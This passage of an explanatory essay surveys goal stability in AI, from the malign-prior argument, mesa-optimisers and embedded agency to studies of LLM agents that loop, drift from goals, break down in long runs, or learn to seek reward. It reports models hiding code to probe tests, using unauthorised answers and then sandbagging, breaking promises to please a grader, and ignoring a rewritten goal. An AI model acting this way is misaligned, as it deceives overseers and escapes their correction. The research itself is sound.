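Christiano retold the argument as a story in the exchange *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilisation discovers that its physics is suspiciously simple to compute, and devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to influencing whoever may be reading the output, without ever learning whether this works. Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't know which output rule applies. If there are 80 output instructions with three options each, there are 3^80 equally likely rules, and even very intelligent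 inhabitants can do no better than chance. Christiano replied that they could aim at many rules at once and ignore those they can't affect. They only need to control a larger share of the possible rules than the share that reads one particular camera on Earth.

Cole Wyeth had rejected the argument but partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior doesn't account for the fact that whatever computes a prediction must be somewhere in the universe. Under that prior, it is therefore a coincidence in need of explanation that the data comes from an inhabited planet rather than the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about decision makers would be a simple explanation. But Wyeth lists many conditions for this. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce life quickly and have spare computing power, and the simulators must care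 a great deal about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) thinks a more general argument can be made without the universal prior.

Limiting running time is a partial defence. In the ordering that Levin's search uses, a program that simulates a universe for 2^200 steps counts as 200 bits longer. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, and pointed out that this limits the predictor's total error. Another replied that this doesn't determine when the errors occur. A limit of 400 bits allows about 60 predictions that each give the true outcome only a 1 per cent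 chance, and a program with its own goals could save these errors for the moments that matter most.

Training a neural network is also a search through programs, though simulated civilisations are a remote worry there. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask what happens if training finds a model that runs its own search. They call this model a mesa-optimiser. It picks plans by an internal standard, the mesa-objective, which may differ from the standard that training used to select the model. Suppose developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things does just as well in training as one that seeks doors. When the doors are blue and other objects are red, the agent that seeks red things will skilfully navigate to the wrong objects.

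Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training would favour an inner search. Training can tune the network separately for each of N situations, or it can build in a general search that works in all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 units of effort to spend, and a search of strength x costs x² units. Each situation then benefits by

(1,000 − x²) / N + x.

With 2 situations, the best choice of x is 1, so there is hardly any inner search. With 40 situations it is 20, which gives each situation a total of 35 units, compared with 25 from tuning alone. "Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts that favouring short programs will make mesa-optimisers more likely, because a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze. Favouring fast programs should make them less likely. Levin's search favours programs that are short and fast, but penalises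 slowness only mildly.

The most worrying possibility is a model that understands the training objective and meets it only until training ends. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how hard it would be to rule this out by testing. Suppose a program must output 1 forever and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. If we can't understand its code, we can only watch its output. Among all programs of length L that ever output a 0, the longest wait before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of L. The halting problem therefore limits what people can learn about a program from its past behaviour.

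Whether this threatens the searcher depends on how it uses the results. If the task is to factor a number, a program with sinister aims poses no threat as long as it can only return an output, because the checker tests the whole answer before anyone uses it. With predictions and policies, the checks cover only past cases, so the program can still cause harm in a later one. The searcher's behaviour may then stop serving its own standard, even though that standard hasn't changed. If the searcher adopts such a program as its successor, stability across self-modification also fails.

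Better design is therefore a full answer for goals that can be checked and a partial one for other goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training systems on narrow tasks, and didn't think that the systems of 2019 contained dangerous mesa-optimisers. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments for fearing a very advanced system trained to imitate humans, including Christiano's and the one about deceptive models, and conclude that all six are mistaken. Their defence covers imitation of humans, so it would not automatically extend to a search that selects whatever program gets the best results.

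### An agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and never has to worry that the game will alter their brain. An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to change. It is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world, and it is made of ordinary parts that its own actions can damage or replace.

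An embedded agent stores its objective in a physical part of the world. Levin's search has no step that changes its checker, but a fire in the building could still damage the hardware that stores it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent's future self is part of its environment, so keeping its own goals over time is not deeply different from building a successor that shares them. All the difficulties of trusting a successor then apply to an agent that merely wants to stay as it is. This threatens stability during deliberation as well as across self-modification, because the agent cannot assume that its standard will survive a long calculation.

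Reasoning about itself can also lead an embedded agent to a bad decision. In one example, an agent may take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0" had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself, so it takes the $5 if it searches long enough to find the proof.

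Every computation here halts, the goal never changes, and thinking longer doesn't help. The agent needs a better way to reason about actions it won't take, and Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an open problem.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine how badly AIXI does without the separation between agent and world. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single set of hypotheses to predict both its own actions and its inputs. They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, it can fail to learn even an environment where each input repeats the agent's last action. This failure may never occur when the agent chooses its own actions. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

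They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers developed. It has access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same oracle. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. The agent can treat itself as one more program in its world, and an ordinary computer can approximate it ever more closely. But the model still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent that improves itself. Wyeth's *AIXI Agent foundations* takes the optimistic view that many problems of embedded agents have solutions within this theory or won't arise in practice.

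For the objective itself, Demski and Garrabrant favour an agent that judges plans by its present utility function, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does. This protects the objective from deliberate changes but not from accidents. It also leaves a loophole if the objective is to satisfy people, because the agent could give them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

### When the concepts in a goal stop applying

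An agent's objective can also stay unchanged but lose its meaning when the agent adopts a new model of the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. Before it can plan, it has to work out what its old goal requires in the new terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains.

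De Blanc translates the goal by matching the two models. A small program looks for maps between the two models' states, one in each direction, so that each model predicts the other's behaviour and observations as well as possible. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best maps the program found in ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. As hoped, the translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor.

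Other goals are harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. That cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no cell in the longer corridor is both. De Blanc's map would give the fourth cell full value and the middle cell about half. These values are reasonable, but the original goal doesn't determine them.

This case supports Clark more than the others do, because the objective itself has to change in some sense, and it is no longer obvious what "the same goal" means. Stability in deliberation is at risk whenever the agent learns something fundamental, as is stability across self-modification if a successor has a different model of the world. But translating a goal into a new model is different from giving it up, and boredom doesn't help the agent work out the translation.

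Some goals avoid the problem. No discovery in physics would change what counts as a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so the agent working on the conjecture can keep its checker. AIXI avoids the problem because its goal depends only on its inputs, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because it gives the agent an incentive to manipulate them. Demski and Garrabrant observe that human values can survive radical changes in physical theory because people value things like tables and chairs, which belong to high-level descriptions of the world. They don't know what would happen if those descriptions changed radically too.

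A designer could also fix both the goal and the rule for translating it in advance. De Blanc suggests that programmers specify the objective in one model they understand, then have the rule extend it to all the other models before they switch the agent on. The agent would then never need to abandon its objective, however much it learned, but it would be only as reliable as the rule. De Blanc's own rule covers only models with a finite number of states, and computing it becomes impractical when that number is large.

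## What AI agents in use do

In an AI agent built on a language model, the model takes in a text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). An outer program carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running code or sending an email, and adds the results to the text. The agent's goal is usually a few sentences near the start of that text, in the system prompt. The agent has nothing like the checker in Levin's search, and nothing protects those sentences from the influence of later text. How the model responds to them depends on its training.

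Clark and his critics were arguing about minds with a definite top goal, so neither side's claims fit these agents exactly. The agents can still fail in ways that matter to the dispute. They can get stuck, repeating themselves without making progress. They can gradually drift from their assigned goal. They can also pursue a substitute goal picked up in training, such as a high score from whatever grades their work. The halting argument implies only that agents will get stuck, and the evidence suggests that they do so for a different reason.

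### Models that repeat themselves

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and sometimes they repeat the same passage over and over. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. It counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

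How often a model loops depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Every open reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37 per cent. Most models also looped more on harder problems. One small model looped in 51 per cent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 per cent to the easiest.

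That small model had learned from the outputs of a larger one. It looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while the larger model looped in only 4 per cent. If the small model had learned the larger one's behaviour perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues think that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the right next step follows 70 per cent of the time and a return to an earlier point 30 per cent. If the model can't tell the right step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70 per cent over all five, giving each 14 per cent. Going back still has 30 per cent, making it the most likely step, so at temperature 0 the model goes back every time. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a maze-like task with these proportions. At temperature 0 it reached the goal in about 5 per cent of tests, although picking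 one of the five paths at random would have succeeded in 20 per cent.

In another version of the task, all the paths were equally likely in the training examples. The model learned a slight preference for some of them, and this preference stayed much the same each time it returned to the junction. At temperature 0 it kept trying the same paths and found the goal 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent at higher temperatures. When the training examples favoured untried paths, the loops disappeared even at temperature 0. This is a little like training in the boredom that Clark recommended, and it required no change to the goal.

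A higher temperature makes up for some learning errors but doesn't remove them. In one version of the first task, the model's responses at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because a model becomes more confident in continuing a passage each time it repeats it.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division, path planning and logical paradoxes. The worst open model looped on 62 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading commercial models of 2025, looped on about 5 per cent when they reasoned before answering, and on none of the contest problems used for comparison. Loops of repeated digits persisted even at temperature 1.

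Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with the findings of Pipis and colleagues. The figures from Duan and colleagues suggest that the link depends on the model family. Among Qwen-based models that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the looping rate fell from 62 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 50 per cent at 32 billion, but in the Qwen3 family it stayed at around 30 per cent.

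The halting problem doesn't explain these loops. Clark's argument needs pursuits that never end and show no sign of being endless, whereas counting repeated phrases is enough to detect a looping model. Duan and colleagues also distinguished looping from normal reasoning with over 99 per cent accuracy by examining two models' internal activity. In loops of repeated statements, the model starts repeating ideas before it repeats exact wording, so a monitor can detect the loop early. Such a monitor would do the job of the separate thread that Powell proposed to Clark in 2009.

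### Agents that repeat their actions

Agents also repeat actions. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a request to a tool and got the same result. A loop in this sense can be a single wasted step, which is much milder than an endless computation. In all six models they compared, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one, at average rates of 59.5 and 33.4 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48 and 12 per cent.

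Agents loop partly because they lose the record of what they have tried. Turing's clerk had everything needed to continue in his note and tape, but an agent on a long task often has to replace its full history with a summary, which may leave out earlier attempts. On a set of tasks that require many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29 per cent of runs with its full history and in 57 per cent with summaries. When Chen and colleagues deleted the latest action from the model's history, the model immediately repeated that action 49 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the action was left in.

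Better notes don't fully solve the problem. With summaries, a quarter of the runs repeated a request that still appeared word for word in the text. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that refused repeated requests and returned the earlier result. In 71 per cent of tasks, the model kept proposing requests it had already made, about as often as without the filter.

They had more success with training. They used each repeated action as an example of what to avoid, and the first different, non-looping action later in the same run as an example of what to do. This cut the share of runs with loops from 57 to 6 per cent and the average number of steps from 15 to fewer than 5. But the share of tasks solved rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent, so for this model, looping was apparently more a symptom of failure than its cause. A larger model in the same family improved more, from 37.7 to 44.8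 per cent.

External randomness may also help agents. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model that acted on noisy observations fell into fewer loops, though more noise did not always mean fewer loops. A higher temperature has a similar effect.

An agent can also start an endless process without getting stuck itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with access to email, chat and files that readily responded to harmless requests by starting background programs with no stopping condition. The programs didn't block the agents' other work, as defenders of interleaving would predict, but they kept using resources.

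### Limits in the outer program

Developers guard against endless runs mostly in the outer program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting the number of steps per task, to 50 for example, and checking for repeated requests and for whether the agent's situation has changed recently. All these checks are sure to finish because they examine only what has happened so far. The book also recommends saving the agent's state when it fails so it can resume the task later.

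A step limit restricts how long an agent can run without changing its instructions, much as AIXItl's time limit restricts each of its candidate programs. But a fixed limit of 50 steps will always cut off a 60-step solution, whereas Levin's search doubles its limit in every phase and would eventually allow enough steps.

The limits work only if developers use them properly. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one, the program called the model again whenever the model's output included a web search request, and added each request to a growing history. The loop would stop only when an output contained no such request.

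Hou and colleagues' scanner checks whether some limit in the code covers each repeating path. This is easier than deciding whether an agent would ever stop, which no scanner could do for every project. The scanner can therefore flag a program that would have stopped anyway. It also can't detect an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress. The confirmed cases come from less than 1 per cent of the projects, but the scanner may have missed others.

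Another common precaution is to run several attempts and keep one that passes a test. This is closer to interleaving, because an attempt that gets stuck doesn't hold up the others. If each attempt gets stuck with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that five attempts all get stuck is 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400. But if the model always gets stuck on three problems in ten and never on the rest, five attempts are no better than one. Real models fall between these two cases, since they loop much more on hard problems. At temperature 0, however, repeated attempts are normally identical, so extra attempts don't help.

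Going back to a point before the loop began and trying something different can help, just as restarting can help a randomised algorithm. Pipis and colleagues took one looping response and gave the text from just before its final loop to the larger teacher model, which continued at temperature 0 and made substantial progress.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

Step limits can end a run that has got stuck, but an agent that drifts may look productive throughout. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to catch because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". Checking only the final result may reveal drift after the agent has already done a lot of work.

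In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks served one goal and some the other. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal but contained no direct instruction to switch. The main drift score compares the agent's investments under this pressure with those it made without it. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal without pressure, and 60 per cent with it, would score 0.2.

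The four models in the study, all from 2024, drifted in both directions. With a plain prompt to maximise profits, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. An extra instruction to pursue only that goal and completely ignore emissions removed most of the drift.

A second test more directly tests the distinction between final goals and subgoals. The agent's system prompt gave it the goal of reducing emissions, with making money first as a step towards that. After a certain point, the agent had to return to the main goal and sell its high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of making money, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

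Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing what came before the switch. Agents drifted little when the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so distance from the system prompt doesn't seem to explain the drift. Agents drifted more when the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text. The researchers think agents mainly copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though many of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

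*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure, these models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds, so the scores from 2024 are out of date.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some agents wrote down the correct goal but didn't fully carry it out. In the version with a temporary subgoal, many invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Some of this may reflect unclear instructions rather than drift, since GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the goal also applied to stocks it already held.

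Another of Menon and colleagues' tests had almost the opposite result. Partway through a run, they rewrote the system prompt to change the agent's goal from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. This probably has the same cause as the drift, though it may look like a very stable goal. In both cases, the agent kept doing what the earlier text showed an agent doing, regardless of its instructions.

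None of this follows from the halting argument. Clark worried about a mind that couldn't give up its goal, whereas these agents drift from theirs too easily. The drift involves no endless computation, and the agents don't abandon the goal because it looks hopeless. These results don't support the orthodox reply either. Bostrom's agent protects its final goal because it judges the future by what it now wants, and an agent that takes up another goal by copying its own transcript makes no such judgement.

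### Breakdowns over long runs

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had agents run a simulated vending machine, a simple job that lasts a long time. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered goods by email, stocked the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with $2,218 on average, though it sold nothing in its worst run. The one human who tried the job finished with $844.

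These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with vending machines at several sites, notes that a second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and that in a variant, several agents compete. How the runs failed is still informative, because the tasks were easy and every model had runs that went wrong.

Typically, an agent assumed that its goods had arrived as soon as the delivery date came, though they were due later that day, and its attempt to stock the machine failed. The agents then invented an explanation and acted on it, where a person would have waited or checked again. One began typing its tool requests as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. A monitor could easily have detected that this agent was stuck.

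In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. It replied to a standard message to continue its mission by saying that no mission could continue, although it still had $476.

The halting argument doesn't cover this kind of failure, and the failure counts against Clark's remedy. The agent was able to abandon its goal, and did so because it mistakenly believed the goal had become impossible. It would have done better to keep the goal and check its stock again. Being able to quit helps only if the agent can judge reasonably well when a task is hopeless.

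Clark might point out that the agents also got stuck when they had little reason to hurry. Without the daily fee, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more and seemed to fall into a loop of waiting for the next day. This fits the earlier point that a mind that loses nothing by taking more time has no reason to stop what it is doing. But the result comes from only five runs of a weak model, and Backlund and Petersson warn that its results varied a lot.

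Running out of memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. The agents saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept making sales for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Across the nine models, there was almost no correlation between when the memory filled up and when sales stopped. In a separate test, agents with more memory did worse.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

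*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that does without proofs. Its agents are coding programs built on language models, and they improve themselves by editing their own code. The system keeps an archive of agents and chooses some as parents to produce modified versions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the design "relaxes the proof requirement to empirical validation", so a new agent has to do well on tests.

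The archive has some of the benefits of interleaving. It lets the system return to an older agent and, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), explore several lines of development in parallel.

The agents can rewrite their own code, but they can't change the process that maintains the archive and chooses the parents, so that process is protected much as a separate objective would be. *Darwin Godel Machine* leaves letting agents change it for future work. Later systems such as Hyperagents have made the procedure for modifying agents editable too, which gives the agents more freedom but leaves less of the system fixed.

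Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because no agent has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, but it gives much weaker evidence than a proof would. If a rewrite introduces a fault that shows up in one task in a thousand, the chance that a test of 200 tasks misses it is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent. A process that accepts hundreds of rewrites on such evidence is likely to let some faults through. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a later design that the survey describes, tries to judge an agent by its whole line of descendants. This helps to find agents that lead to further improvements, but it still relies on tests.

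Another weakness of tests is that an agent can do well on them without doing what they are supposed to measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples from recent models. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face. One of Anthropic's Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A self-improving system that selects agents by their scores could select for this behaviour.

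### When training replaces the goal

Højmark and colleagues studied whether training itself can give a model a substitute goal. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to do what they intend scores no better than one that aims for whatever the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the second aim reward-seeking.

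A model that follows only its developers' wishes and one that seeks reward behave differently only if the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. To create such a conflict, Højmark and colleagues took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other's, this is reversed. A model that follows its developers' wishes should be more honest in the first case, and a reward-seeker in the second. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards would have worked less well, since a capable model may recognise this as a test.

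They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
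|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. In the written reasoning of some responses, it described the conflict and then sided with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or European law as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the others against each other, which suggests the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. But the trend was weaker or uncertain on some tasks, and the versions of o3 in the study had not had the safety training that a released model would get.

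The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users sometimes still appeared to side with the grader. The method also detected a change in an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model.

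Training can spread a trait even if the grader never rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. In the simplest case, the change in a trait's share equals its covariance with reward divided by the average reward. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them right, and mentions the grader in 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If training keeps only the right answers, the share that mention the grader rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though mentioning it was not itself rewarded. In a small simulated model, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, as the equation predicts.

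*Physics of RL* uses a toy model of when reward-seeking should win out over ordinary skills, and suggests that more varied training makes this more likely. Suppose 1,000 training tasks are split evenly across 10 environments. A skill that works in only one environment gets practiced on 100 tasks, or on only 10 if there are 100 environments. A habit of working out what the grader wants is useful in every environment, so it gets practiced on all 1,000 tasks in both cases. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This is a hypothesis about real systems, since some honest skills, such as arithmetic, are also useful almost everywhere.

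A substitute goal differs from drift because it is already present when a run begins, and the agent may pursue it consistently throughout. The theory of learned optimisers, unlike the halting argument, predicted this, giving the example of an agent that learns to seek red things instead of doors. Being able to drop its goal wouldn't reliably help such a model, because it would have no obvious reason to adopt the goal its developers intended.

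Interleaving may make things worse when the test is flawed. Suppose a task is too hard for an agent to solve honestly, but the agent finds a way to fool the test in one attempt out of a hundred. A single attempt will almost always fail, and the developers will know it failed. If the agent makes 100 independent attempts and the outer program keeps any that passes, the developers have a 63 per cent chance of receiving a false solution.
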